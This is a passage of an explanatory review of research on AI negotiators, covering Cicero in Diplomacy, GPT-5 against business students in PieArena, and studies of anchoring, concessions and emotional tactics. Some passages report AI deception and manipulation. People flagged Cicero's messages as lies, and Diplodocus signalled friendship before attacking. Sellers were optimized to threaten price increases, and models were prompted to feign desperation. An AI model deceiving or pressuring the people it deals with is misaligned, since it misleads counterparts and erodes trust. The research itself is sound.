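The league results do not show how much the messages contributed, because Meta's team did not enter a version of Cicero that sent no messages. The paper includes a conversation in which Cicero, playing France, refuses to let Turkey have Tunis. It suggests Serbia and Rome instead, and when Turkey objects that these are impossible to take, it sets out the moves and persuades Turkey. This is good bargaining, but it comes from a test game in which one of the paper's authors played Turkey.

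In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined the messages more closely in 24 new games. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, with ten minutes per turn. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero filled the other seats. The players knew in advance that they would face a computer.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Per seat, Cicero won 20 percent of the time and people won at most 6 percent, which is still a large gap. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but its average as Italy was 4.1, close to people's 3.9. Each comparison includes only a handful of human players, so the differences between countries are uncertain.

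To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before talking. Cicero already stored its own plans. A suggestion succeeded if the recipient ended up making a move that a message had proposed and that had not been in the original plan. A language parser, trained on nearly 9,000 hand-annotated utterances, found the suggestions. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages, with these rates of success:

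| Sender | Persuading people | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People changed another person's plans about twice as often per attempt as Cicero did. The 21.1 percent figure comes from roughly 180 attempts, and the parser made errors, but the gap is wide enough that it is probably real.

The difference may not be entirely one of skill. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were machines. They marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often. A good proposal will fail if the recipient distrusts the sender. Cicero also tends to ask for orders that the recipient is likely to give anyway. Such requests can help two players coordinate, but they do not count as persuasion under this definition, because the recipient already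 planned to make the move.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games without human players, with Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three exchanged either normal messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages taken from old games. The better of the first two conditions was worth 0.2 supply centers more than random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more.

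Meaningful talk therefore made little difference among copies of Cicero. It is less clear whether the same holds among people, since the table shows that Cicero is much harder to talk out of a plan than a person is. Human opponents who received random messages would probably have stopped cooperating with the sender and might have joined forces against it. Cicero has still not been tested in games with people while silent or sending random messages.

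In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later tested whether Cicero's messages or its moves were more useful to human players. They had Cicero advise 41 people in 12 games. Each turn, the system randomly gave a player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Other copies of Cicero played in the games and won eight of them.

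Novices accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves but only 6.3 percent of the suggested messages. Veterans accepted 6.4 percent of the moves and 3.4 percent of the messages. These rates understate how much players used the messages, since they often sent the same idea in their own words. Still, players who received only message advice did slightly worse than the model would otherwise predict, those who received only move advice did slightly better, and those who received both gained the most. All of these effects on supply centers were small. The messages may have helped only when the player could see the plan behind them.

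In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, and in the other four the novices finished with more supply centers than they started with. Gu and colleagues also note that when a player wanted an alliance, the system sometimes recommended moves that the would-be ally would see as hostile. This fault fits Cicero's design, because Cicero reasons about dialogue only through the orders for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

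Players can also negotiate through their moves. Meta's Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, once invaded one of Zijlstra's home territories, then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, which served only to signal friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a weak spot, Diplodocus attacked it. Dharna and colleagues also report that Zijlstra later copied some of Diplodocus's strategies and for a long time matched its results in a tournament.

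Cicero seems to have won mainly because it chose better orders than people did, while its messages were good enough to keep alliances going. Zijlstra's account of the accepted apologies suggests that the messages sometimes did more, but it is one developer's recollection and doesn't include a count of how often the excuse worked. The result is therefore weaker evidence about negotiation than the name Diplomacy implies. In the sale of a used car, the buyer and seller have no orders to choose after they finish talking. A planner could still choose the offers, but it would need a reliable way to value them, which for Cicero required a game with fixed rules and a record of 125,261 earlier games.

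### Diplomacy with newer language models

Some later work improves on Cicero's choice of moves, which was already strong. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, which avoids searching through the enormous number of combinations. The model surpassed Cicero's performance with 1.5 percent as much training data. The work does not test whether the model can win a person's cooperation.

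In other projects, general-purpose models play all seven seats and write both the orders and the messages. The media company Every streamed a tournament between 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to see whether they would keep their word. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets models play the full game without special training, whereas Cicero had to be trained on millions of human messages. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. However, a message succeeds in these games if another language model acts on it, and the 2017 experiments showed that this can be a poor predictor of what people will do.

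In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from recorded webDiplomacy games between people for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. All eight were more common in years when a player gained supply centers, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, followed by building rapport. Winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of supply centers.

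This fits the view that talk matters among people but doesn't prove it, because committed players may both write more and plan better, and a player whose attack is going well has more to discuss. Predictions from the tactics about whether a player would gain supply centers were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Li and colleagues then had three small open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from the recorded games. All three fell short of people in reassuring the other player and sharing personal thoughts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 differed most from people overall, especially in how it discussed moves and passed on information. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining ground brought all three models closer to the human mix of tactics, especially in rapport,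 compliments and apologies. None of the models played a game, so the study doesn't show whether writing more like a successful player would have won them more support.

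## Current models against trained human negotiators

In PieArena, GPT-5 negotiated a business-school case against students at an elite American business school who had just finished a semester-long negotiation course. GPT-5 had only written instructions for the case and had to judge each offer itself, whereas Cicero had a planner that could calculate what a move was worth.

### The protocol and the scoring

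Zhu and colleagues built a website for these matches and kept PieArena's limit of six rounds. To close a deal, either side could send a form with the proposed terms, and the other had to return a form with identical terms. If the forms differed, the session ended at once.

Raw payoffs would be a poor basis for comparison, because the cases use different units and a party with a valuable BATNA does well even if it bargains badly. Surplus shares remove both problems. They also allow a ranking across cases, for which Zhu and colleagues use this formula:

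```
expected share of side 1 = logistic( skill of side 1 − skill of side 2
                                     + γ × first speaker + role advantage )

logistic(x)   = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
first speaker = 1 if side 1 writes first, −1 if side 2 does
```

Two equally skilled parties with no other advantage would each expect half the surplus. Zhu and colleagues fitted the formula to thousands of games between models and found that some advantages were large. In Service Quote, where the parties haggle over the price of a job, a model that wrote first could expect 46 percent of the surplus instead of 50. A model in the better of the two roles could expect 62 percent against an equally skilled opponent.

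Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models when selecting the 13 in the ranking. Of these, 232 responded reliably. The researchers ran each of the 232 six times on Site Purchase, the case with no bargaining zone, and only 149 walked away every time. Of those, 20 completed a job-offer case without an error in six attempts. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and unstable models and added newer ones to reach the final 13. These models still differ widely in how often they lie and how well they add up their own points.

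### Notes and a plan before each message

Zhu and colleagues tested each model with and without a planning aid, which consists of two extra prompts whose output the counterpart never sees. Before each message, the first prompt has the model update its notes on the talks: each side's latest offers, the counterpart's best package so far, where the counterpart has conceded or resisted, and which terms probably matter to the counterpart. The model must label its inferences as hypotheses. The second prompt has the model use these notes to set a goal for the round and draft an offer.

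Suppose the model is a job candidate, and the recruiter has twice refused to move the start date but has offered extra vacation without being asked. The notes would list the start date as probably important to the recruiter and vacation as probably unimportant. The plan might then be to accept the early start in return for a larger signing bonus.

Some of the instructions address faults of earlier systems. If an argument failed in the last round, the model should try a different one, whereas the 2017 negotiation models built by Lewis and colleagues kept rewording the same demand. If the counterpart retreats from an earlier offer, the model should remind them of it.

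The researchers call this a shared-intentionality harness, after the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how people collaborate. The name suggests more cooperation than the prompts require, since they tell the model to get as much value as it can for its own side.

### A property price and a job offer

GPT-5 negotiated with students in two cases, under rather different conditions.

| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
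|---|---|---|
| Terms | Price only | Seven |
| Setting | Last lecture of the course | Take-home assignment after coaching |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's planning aid | With or without, at random | Always with |
| Completed sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions ending in a deal | 82 | 51 |
| Deals in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Students' surplus share | 39.7% | 53.8% |
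| 95% confidence interval | 35.5% to 44.2% | 44.5% to 62.9% |

For the main analysis, Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled deals so that students and GPT-5 wrote first equally often. They also balanced the use of the planning aid in Main Street and the two roles in Hire Talent.

In Main Street, the seller's and buyer's reservation values were $200,000 apart. GPT-5 captured an average of $120,551 of this surplus, or 60.3 percent, and the students captured $79,449. GPT-5's share was 58.1 percent without the planning aid and 62.4 percent with it. Both shares are significantly above half, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The parties negotiated only over price, so there were no trades between issues that the aid could help find.

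The gap between GPT-5 and the students is unlikely to be due to chance, but skill may not explain all of it. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students played Main Street against each other, so there is no baseline for how two students would split the deal. If the buyer in Main Street has as large an advantage as the better role in Service Quote, a buyer no more skilled than the students would have taken about as much as GPT-5 did.

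Games between models suggest that GPT-5's role does not fully explain its lead over students. GPT-5 played both roles in Service Quote and took an average of 63.1 percent from the other 12 models when none of them had the planning aid. It is therefore probably good at haggling over a price, but the size of its lead will remain uncertain until some students play the buyer.

The students' incentives may also have favored GPT-5. Students who made a deal at any price entered a lottery for $200, so those who cared about the prize had a reason to accept a poor offer instead of walking away. Students also received individual feedback and wrote an analysis of their own performance in place of a final paper, which should have encouraged them to try. Zhu and colleagues cite Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's 1999 review of 74 experiments, which found that payment made little difference to average behavior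 in bargaining. But that review compared levels of payment for performance, and the lottery did not reward performance.

Leaving out the failed talks has little effect on the comparison. Both sides get zero surplus when they fail to agree, so including the seven failures in Main Street would lower GPT-5's average to about $111,000 and the students' to about $73,000 without changing the ratio. But even the full set of 89 completed sessions would exclude any student who gave up partway through.

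The students had better conditions in Hire Talent. Just before the assignment, they were taught to trade concessions across several terms, the skill this case requires. They took 53.8 percent of the surplus on average and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

The confidence interval runs from a modest lead for GPT-5 to a large one for the students, so the result does not prove that they are equal. The interval is wide because results in Hire Talent vary a great deal. The fitted formula implies that, between evenly matched models, shares typically differ from the average by about 27 percentage points in Hire Talent, compared with 13 in Service Quote. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equal as if one is better. They claim only that they found no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

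The result still reflects well on the students, who were competitive with the strongest version of GPT-5, the strongest model available to the researchers. In games between models that all had the planning aid, GPT-5 ranked first of the 13 in Hire Talent, narrowly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Coaching may explain why these students did better than those from the same course who lost clearly in Main Street, but the number of terms, the roles and the setting also changed, and there was no group of uncoached students for comparison. Students working at home may also have had more time, or help from a spreadsheet or another chatbot.

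It is also unclear how far the results extend to experienced negotiators. Only 28 of the 68 students in the Main Street analysis, and 18 of the 40 in Hire Talent, said they were in an MBA program. Most of the others were in different business programs. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz in which professionals did not significantly outperform trained students. But a professional may know the property market or expect to deal with the same buyer again, and a six-round chat about an invented case gives them no chance to use those advantages.

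### How much value a pair creates

Zhu and colleagues used SnyderMed, a job-offer case similar to Hire Talent, to measure how much of the available value a pair finds. Two copies of each model negotiated with each other in 20 talks with the planning aid and 20 without it. The benchmark was 0.874, the average for the 23 pairs of students.

The table gives average scores for seven of the models. The first two score columns cover only talks that ended in a deal. The last two also include talks that ended without one, scored as zero because neither side gained anything.

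| Model (paired with itself) | Deals only, no aid | Deals only, with aid | Deals out of 20, no aid / with aid | All talks, no aid | All talks, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 / 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 / 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19 / 18 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 / 15 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18 / 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
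| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 / 20 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 / 12 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Without the aid, three of the 13 models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) made significantly better deals than the students, and six made significantly worse ones. With the aid, five did better and none did significantly worse.

The weaker models gained most from the aid, partly because they had more room to improve. GPT-5 already created 96 percent of the possible surplus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash created only three quarters. To create the rest, a model has to infer from scattered remarks what the other side cares about, remember it, and combine several terms into one offer. The aid makes the model write out each of these steps, and a stronger model may already do much the same without it.

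o4-mini-high created only 0.780 without the aid and did not gain significantly from it, so room for improvement does not fully explain the gains. When Zhu and colleagues tested the note-taking without the planning, it significantly helped three of 12 models, while the complete aid helped six. Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from notes alone but a great deal once it also had to plan. Notes alone were enough for Grok 4.1 Fast, which suggests that models with similar scores can lack different abilities.

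The aid also reduced the number of verified deals, which averages over completed deals don't show. The total for all 13 models fell from 240 of 260 talks to 222. When talks without a verified deal are counted as zero, the average surplus was about the same with the aid as without it (0.78 and 0.79), and it rose for only five of the models. Some of these failures may have been clerical, because a deal counts only if both copies record exactly the same terms, but two companies whose contracts don't match have no deal either. Anyone adding such an aid to a weaker model should check how many negotiations end in a deal as well as how good the deals are.

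Creating value and claiming it were also separate abilities. Without the aid, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating with each other wasted a fifth of the surplus, but the model took a 58.9 percent share against other models in the multi-issue cases, the highest of all 13. When every model had the aid, its share fell to 50.8 percent. The aid improved the deals Opus 4.5 made with itself, but its rivals also improved.

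A model may find a copy of itself easier to predict than an unfamiliar negotiator, because the copy has the same habits. People negotiated only with GPT-5, which had almost nothing to gain from the aid, so nobody knows whether the aid would help a weaker model reach better deals with a person.

### Similar totals from different trades

In PieArena, models matched or exceeded people on some totals, but they may have bargained differently to do so, as models did in the trading game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. In that game, three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. The players cannot talk. They take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, with nine offers in all.

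In one study, 216 people recruited online played 144 games in groups of three and kept what they gained in one of their two games. Three other kinds of group played from the same starting positions: three GPT-4o agents, three Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and three copies of a program that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the other players' values. In the version with three colors, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o 62 percent. Across the versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent and the Bayesian program 74 to 80 percent.

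People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed more trades that would have left them worse off. The Bayesian program asked for more than it offered, and the other players often refused.

Such different habits can be compatible with a good total. For example, suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90.

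| Trade | Proposer gains | Other player gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 10 blue for 5 green | $0.50 | $6.50 | $7.00 |

The generous proposal doubles the total because it moves more chips to the player who values them. In a group where everyone is generous, each player benefits from the others' offers, so the average looks good. Against a tougher counterpart, a generous player could make generous offers all game and get few in return.

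The experiment compared people with models, but it could not directly test how models do against people because the two never played in the same group. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and newer models such as GPT-5 are evidently less generous, at least when negotiating a price. The researchers also tried two newer small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

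In one version of this game, the language models wrote several possible proposals and then chose among them, but this extra planning did not substantially improve the totals. PieArena's aid also has the model record what the other side seems to want. This may be why it found better deals, though the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

### Supply contracts and newer models

Businesses are more likely to use such models for routine purchasing than for hiring, and some researchers have studied negotiations over supply contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* has models bargain over the quantity and total payment for a wholesale order. It leaves people out so that any difference in results comes from the models, not from how people adapt to a machine or its interface. The paper contrasts this choice with Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), which studies people negotiating supply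 contracts with language models and puts realism ahead of comparison with a theoretical optimum.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) place Chen and Huang's experiment among studies that point to strong connections between how people and models bargain. They also include the chip-trading experiment, despite its different styles of play, so the group seems to allow for large differences in behavior. They list a study by Kirshner and colleagues, in which models reached deals more often than people do, among those that found important differences.

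Vaccaro and Curhan propose running many negotiations between models to estimate how traits such as warmth and dominance affect results, then using smaller samples of people to correct those estimates. PieArena has both kinds of data, but its human matches cover only GPT-5, in two cases. Those matches could reveal a large error in its assessment of GPT-5, but they couldn't correct the ranking of the other 12 models.

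A model's negotiating style also influences the people it deals with. In *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), suppliers bargained with chatbots that used different approaches. When the chatbots were prompted to be competitive, the suppliers' language resembled the chatbots' more closely, which suggests that the suppliers also became more insistent and intimidating. The type of item, routine or hard to obtain, made no significant difference. The students' results in PieArena may therefore depend on how GPT-5 was prompted to behave as well as on its abilities.

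No known study has repeated the PieArena matches with a model released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Later models are generally more capable but not necessarily better negotiators. Zhu and colleagues included GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in their games between models. GPT-5 ranked first overall with and without the planning aid, while GPT-5.2 ranked third without it and ninth with it.

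## Weaknesses in strategy: opening, conceding and reading the other side

GPT-5 took about 60 percent of the surplus in a price negotiation with business students, but that result doesn't show which of its moves helped. Several research groups have therefore studied the moves one at a time, from the first offer to the decision to leave. Nearly all their tests set a model against another model or a program rather than a person.

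### The opening offer

In 2024, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* had GPT-4 sell an object to a copy of itself 100 times. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units of play money, and the buyer's maximum price was between 60 and 80. Final prices tended to be higher when the seller's first offer was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.716. The paper attributes this to anchoring, a bias in which the first number pulls later judgments toward it. However, a seller with a higher cost has good reason to open high and to refuse a low price, so some of the correlation could arise without any bias.

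Oh and colleagues varied the opening price in AgoraBench, their set of simulated markets. When a model selling a camera opened at $520 instead of $550, the average final price fell by $5 to $15 in three sets of games. Letting the buyer open lowered it by another $10 to $21 in two of the sets but raised it by $10 in the third. Anchoring therefore affects these models, but naming a price first is not always an advantage.

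The effect also appears when price is only one of many terms. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and color. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone named and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. The rules may have strengthened this effect. Almost any permitted contract was better than no deal, so neither side had a firm limit that would move the price away from the first one named.

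An opening offer can also reveal private information. In the supply-contract tests of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers who valued the goods highly opened differently from those who did not, so a seller could infer how much a buyer would pay. The final payment followed the opening offer closely when the buyer went first and less closely when the seller did.

### The pace of concessions

GPT-4 usually proposed a price about halfway between the last two offers, even when this made no sense. When *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* gave the buyer a limit about ten times the seller's cost, 41 percent of the buyer's counteroffers were higher than the seller's asking price. Ordinary buyers made this mistake 11 percent of the time.

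Smaller models sometimes move their offers away from the other side's price. In a sample dialogue published by Oh and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini as the buyer offers $480, drops to $475 and then $450, and finally closes the deal at $480. The seller gains nothing by conceding to such a buyer and has little reason to believe it the next time it calls a price final.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe a negotiator's whole series of offers with one curve. They use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and fit the buyer's and seller's offers separately:

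```
offer at turn x:    y(x) = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)
burstiness:         τ    = scaled |a| × scaled b
rigidity index:     CRI  = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)
```

Here d is the center of the curve, b is half the distance the offers can move, a is how fast they move (negative for a seller who comes down), and c sets when most of the movement happens. T is the number of turns. For burstiness, the researchers rescale a and b to between 0 and 1 across all the negotiations in the study.

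Suppose two sellers each negotiate for six turns, both with a center of $235,000 and b = $5,000. The seller with a = −1 concedes abruptly, while the seller with a = −0.25 concedes gradually.

| Turn | Abrupt seller | Gradual seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $239,800 | $237,300 |
| 2 | $238,800 | $236,200 |
| 3 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| 4 | $231,200 | $233,800 |
| 5 | $230,200 | $232,700 |
| 6 | $230,000 | $231,800 |
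| Rigidity index | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The abrupt seller's fast phase lasts 1.32 turns out of six, so its rigidity index is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. If rescaling puts its pace at 0.8 and its range at 0.5, its burstiness is 0.4. The constant 1.32 does not quite match the paper's definition, in which the fast phase ends when concessions slow to half their top speed. That definition gives a constant of 1.76, which would lower the rigidity scores without changing their order.

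Shah and colleagues applied the curve to a house sale. The asking price is $240,000, the seller's limit is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 games against itself, and the researchers compared these games with recordings of people in the same scenario. The table gives the results for talks in ordinary language, with the seller's surplus share calculated from the median price.

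| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's surplus share | Center of buyer's curve | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $225,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $225,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

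People split the surplus evenly, while the model sellers gave most or all of it to the buyers. Some of these sellers revealed early the lowest price they would accept. The median prices hardly changed when the models could exchange only numbers, so the buyers' arguments are unlikely to have caused the sellers' concessions.

The curves are less informative because most talks lasted only five or six turns, so each curve fits four parameters to a handful of offers. A low rigidity score can mean that a buyer conceded steadily or that it never moved, since a flat line has no burst of concessions. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.01 probably reflects a buyer that stayed near $225,000 until the seller gave in. Shah and colleagues call this over-compliance, even though the buyer got the best possible price.

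They also treat the center of the curve as the opening offer, which can't be right for the human negotiators. The human sellers' curves were centered on $229,500, below the buyers', so if these had been opening offers, the two sides would have agreed at once. The buyer prompts published with the study, which come from its tests of bargaining power, give $225,000 as the target price, so the models' "extreme anchors" may partly result from following instructions.

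Other tests also found that sellers were weak, which makes the result more credible. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic trade an object worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, buyers got their way in 63 to 91 percent of disagreements over features such as the model or interior, and sellers did not get a higher price in return. One possible reason is that assistants are trained to please whoever makes a request, which favors buyers.

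### What the other side wants

According to Shah and colleagues, the human negotiators' most common strategy was to listen and ask about the other side's needs. It made up 30 percent of the strategies they used and less than 5 percent of each model's. GPT-4.1 assigned the strategy labels, which agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

Models can often work out what a counterpart wants, but they use that knowledge poorly. Cosentino and colleagues gave some of their car buyers and sellers a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models' private reasoning showed that informed buyers had usually identified those priorities correctly by the middle of the talks. Informed sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the buyer's ideal contract.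 The seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and the share of talks without a deal rose from 13 to 22 percent.

An informed seller should have offered the buyer's favorite color and asked for a higher price in exchange. Cosentino and colleagues tried to encourage this by making both sides name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers then looked more sensible, but the deals wasted as much value as before, and informed pairs failed to agree 20 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. PieArena's planning aid did help weaker models find better deals. It also had them keep notes from round to round, which may matter more than the form of a single offer.

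Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, distinguished between guessing wrongly about the other side and using those guesses badly. In their TERMS-Bench, models bargain over a price with a program that has a hidden limit, urgency and attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 games and reported its beliefs about the program every round.

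The strongest models' beliefs about the hidden facts grew no more accurate over ten rounds, and some grew less accurate. The researchers gave some models the correct probabilities for these facts and, in a separate test, the facts themselves. The correct probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal reference strategy, while the facts closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98 percent of it remained even when the model was given the facts, so its main problem was choosing offers.

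A counterpart's limit is simpler to use than its priorities, because it is a number to aim for. An estimate of the limit can also help if the prompt explains how to use it. Oh and colleagues had buyers guess the seller's cost and calculate what each possible price would be worth. One buyer with a $500 budget guessed a cost of $400 and concluded that paying $450 would capture half the surplus. With this prompt, GPT-4o's average score when buying a single product rose from 1.13 to 1.66 on a scale with a maximum of about 3. The prompt also included feedback on earlier talks, so the cost estimates may not explain the whole gain.

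### Strong and weak positions

A seller with other offers and plenty of time should get more than one who has to sell this week. Shah and colleagues tested this by rewriting the house prompts. They told strong sellers that demand was high and weak sellers that a recession made a sale urgent. Strong buyers had several similar houses to choose from, while weak buyers had no other options and a growing family.

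In ordinary conversation, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six combinations. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the seller was weak or the buyer strong. o4-mini settled at a lower price with a strong seller ($226,300) than with a weak one ($235,000).

Facts about the house had a larger effect. Without them, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in every combination. With a description of the house and the prices of three nearby sales, the median settlement rose to between $230,000 and $233,800. It may be easier for a model to argue from comparable sales than from its own ability to wait.

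The test is flawed, though, because the alternative offer changed only the story and left both sides' limits the same. A real alternative offer changes a party's reservation value. The study also has no human results for these versions, so it is unclear how much people would have responded to the same prompts.

AgoraBench has a similar condition in which the seller is a monopolist. On average, buyers did worse and made fewer deals, as economic theory predicts. GPT-4o's score for a single product fell from 1.34 to 1.14, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 1.23. GPT-4o-mini's price also stayed the same in the house sale. Together, these results suggest that some language models, but not all, are insensitive to bargaining power.

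### Walking away

In a third of the TERMS-Bench games, no price could suit both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in these games, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 0.17 percent of them. The program on the other side never accepts a loss, so a deal was possible only if the model broke its own limit. Some models detected that no deal was possible and left, while others kept making offers. The wider range of models that Zhu and colleagues screened had more trouble with PieArena's case without a bargaining zone, and over a third of them did not always walk away.

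Leaving too soon also loses possible deals. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52 percent of the TERMS-Bench games where one was possible. In a version with business costs, it walked away from 66 percent of the talks, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. Zhang and colleagues then linked such deals into longer sessions with a running cash balance, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them. The five strongest models did not go bankrupt in any session.

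Older models sometimes followed the right rule in one game but failed to apply it in another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* found that GPT-4 accepted nearly any amount above zero, as a player who cares only about money should. When the game had an extra turn and GPT-4 again made the final decision, it often refused small offers, although refusing still left it with nothing. GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it had probably learned the textbook answer from its training data.

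### Pleading, anger and warmth

The best-known result of *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* is that a model could raise its payoff by 20 percent against GPT-4 when prompted to pretend to be desperate and beg. When prompted instead to be cunning and insult its opponent, the model won 82 percent of the ultimatum games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about the same as without the insults, because more games ended with nothing for either side.

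Later models may still yield to pleading, but the evidence is indirect. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gives examples of models reasoning about an opponent who acts desperate. In one, the model calls the emotional appeal a tactic and decides to ignore it. In another, it does not push further because it takes the opponent's emotional state as a sign of their true bottom line.

TERMS-Bench is a broader test with newer models. The program they bargained with could reveal its attitude in its messages or hide it, without affecting its prices. All 13 models took less of the surplus when the messages revealed the attitude, even though this information should have helped them. The loss was 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best bargainer overall. Zhang and colleagues explain that friendly messages led models to concede too much and pressure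 made their play erratic. Strong models are therefore still sensitive to tone, though the effect is small compared with the differences between models.

Sellers can learn to exploit this weakness. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes a method for optimizing a model's emotional tactics. Sellers optimized this way began to threaten price increases and offer good prices only to buyers who decided at once.

When language models negotiate with each other, angry buyers rarely reach a deal. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested five models, assigning buyers and sellers one of six emotions. Angry buyers made a deal 0.39 percent of the time, compared with 28.91 percent for happy buyers, though happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. A buyer's emotion mainly affected whether talks ended in acceptance or rejection, so the low rate for angry buyers doesn't prove that anger drove sellers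 away.

In the largest study of negotiating style, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; later published in PNAS), MIT researchers recruited 278 people from over 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiating agents. The agents then played 180,098 games against each other over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

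Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals, but in completed deals that covered several terms, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more when they completed a deal but more often failed to reach one. Warmth would therefore be worth less to someone with a good alternative to a deal.

The results are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Some successful agents were warm only on the surface. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one called "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions put rapport first but also told it to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. "The Art of the Deal", which was told to be ruthless, claimed little value because other agents kept walking away. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through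 its goals, priorities and limits before every negotiation.

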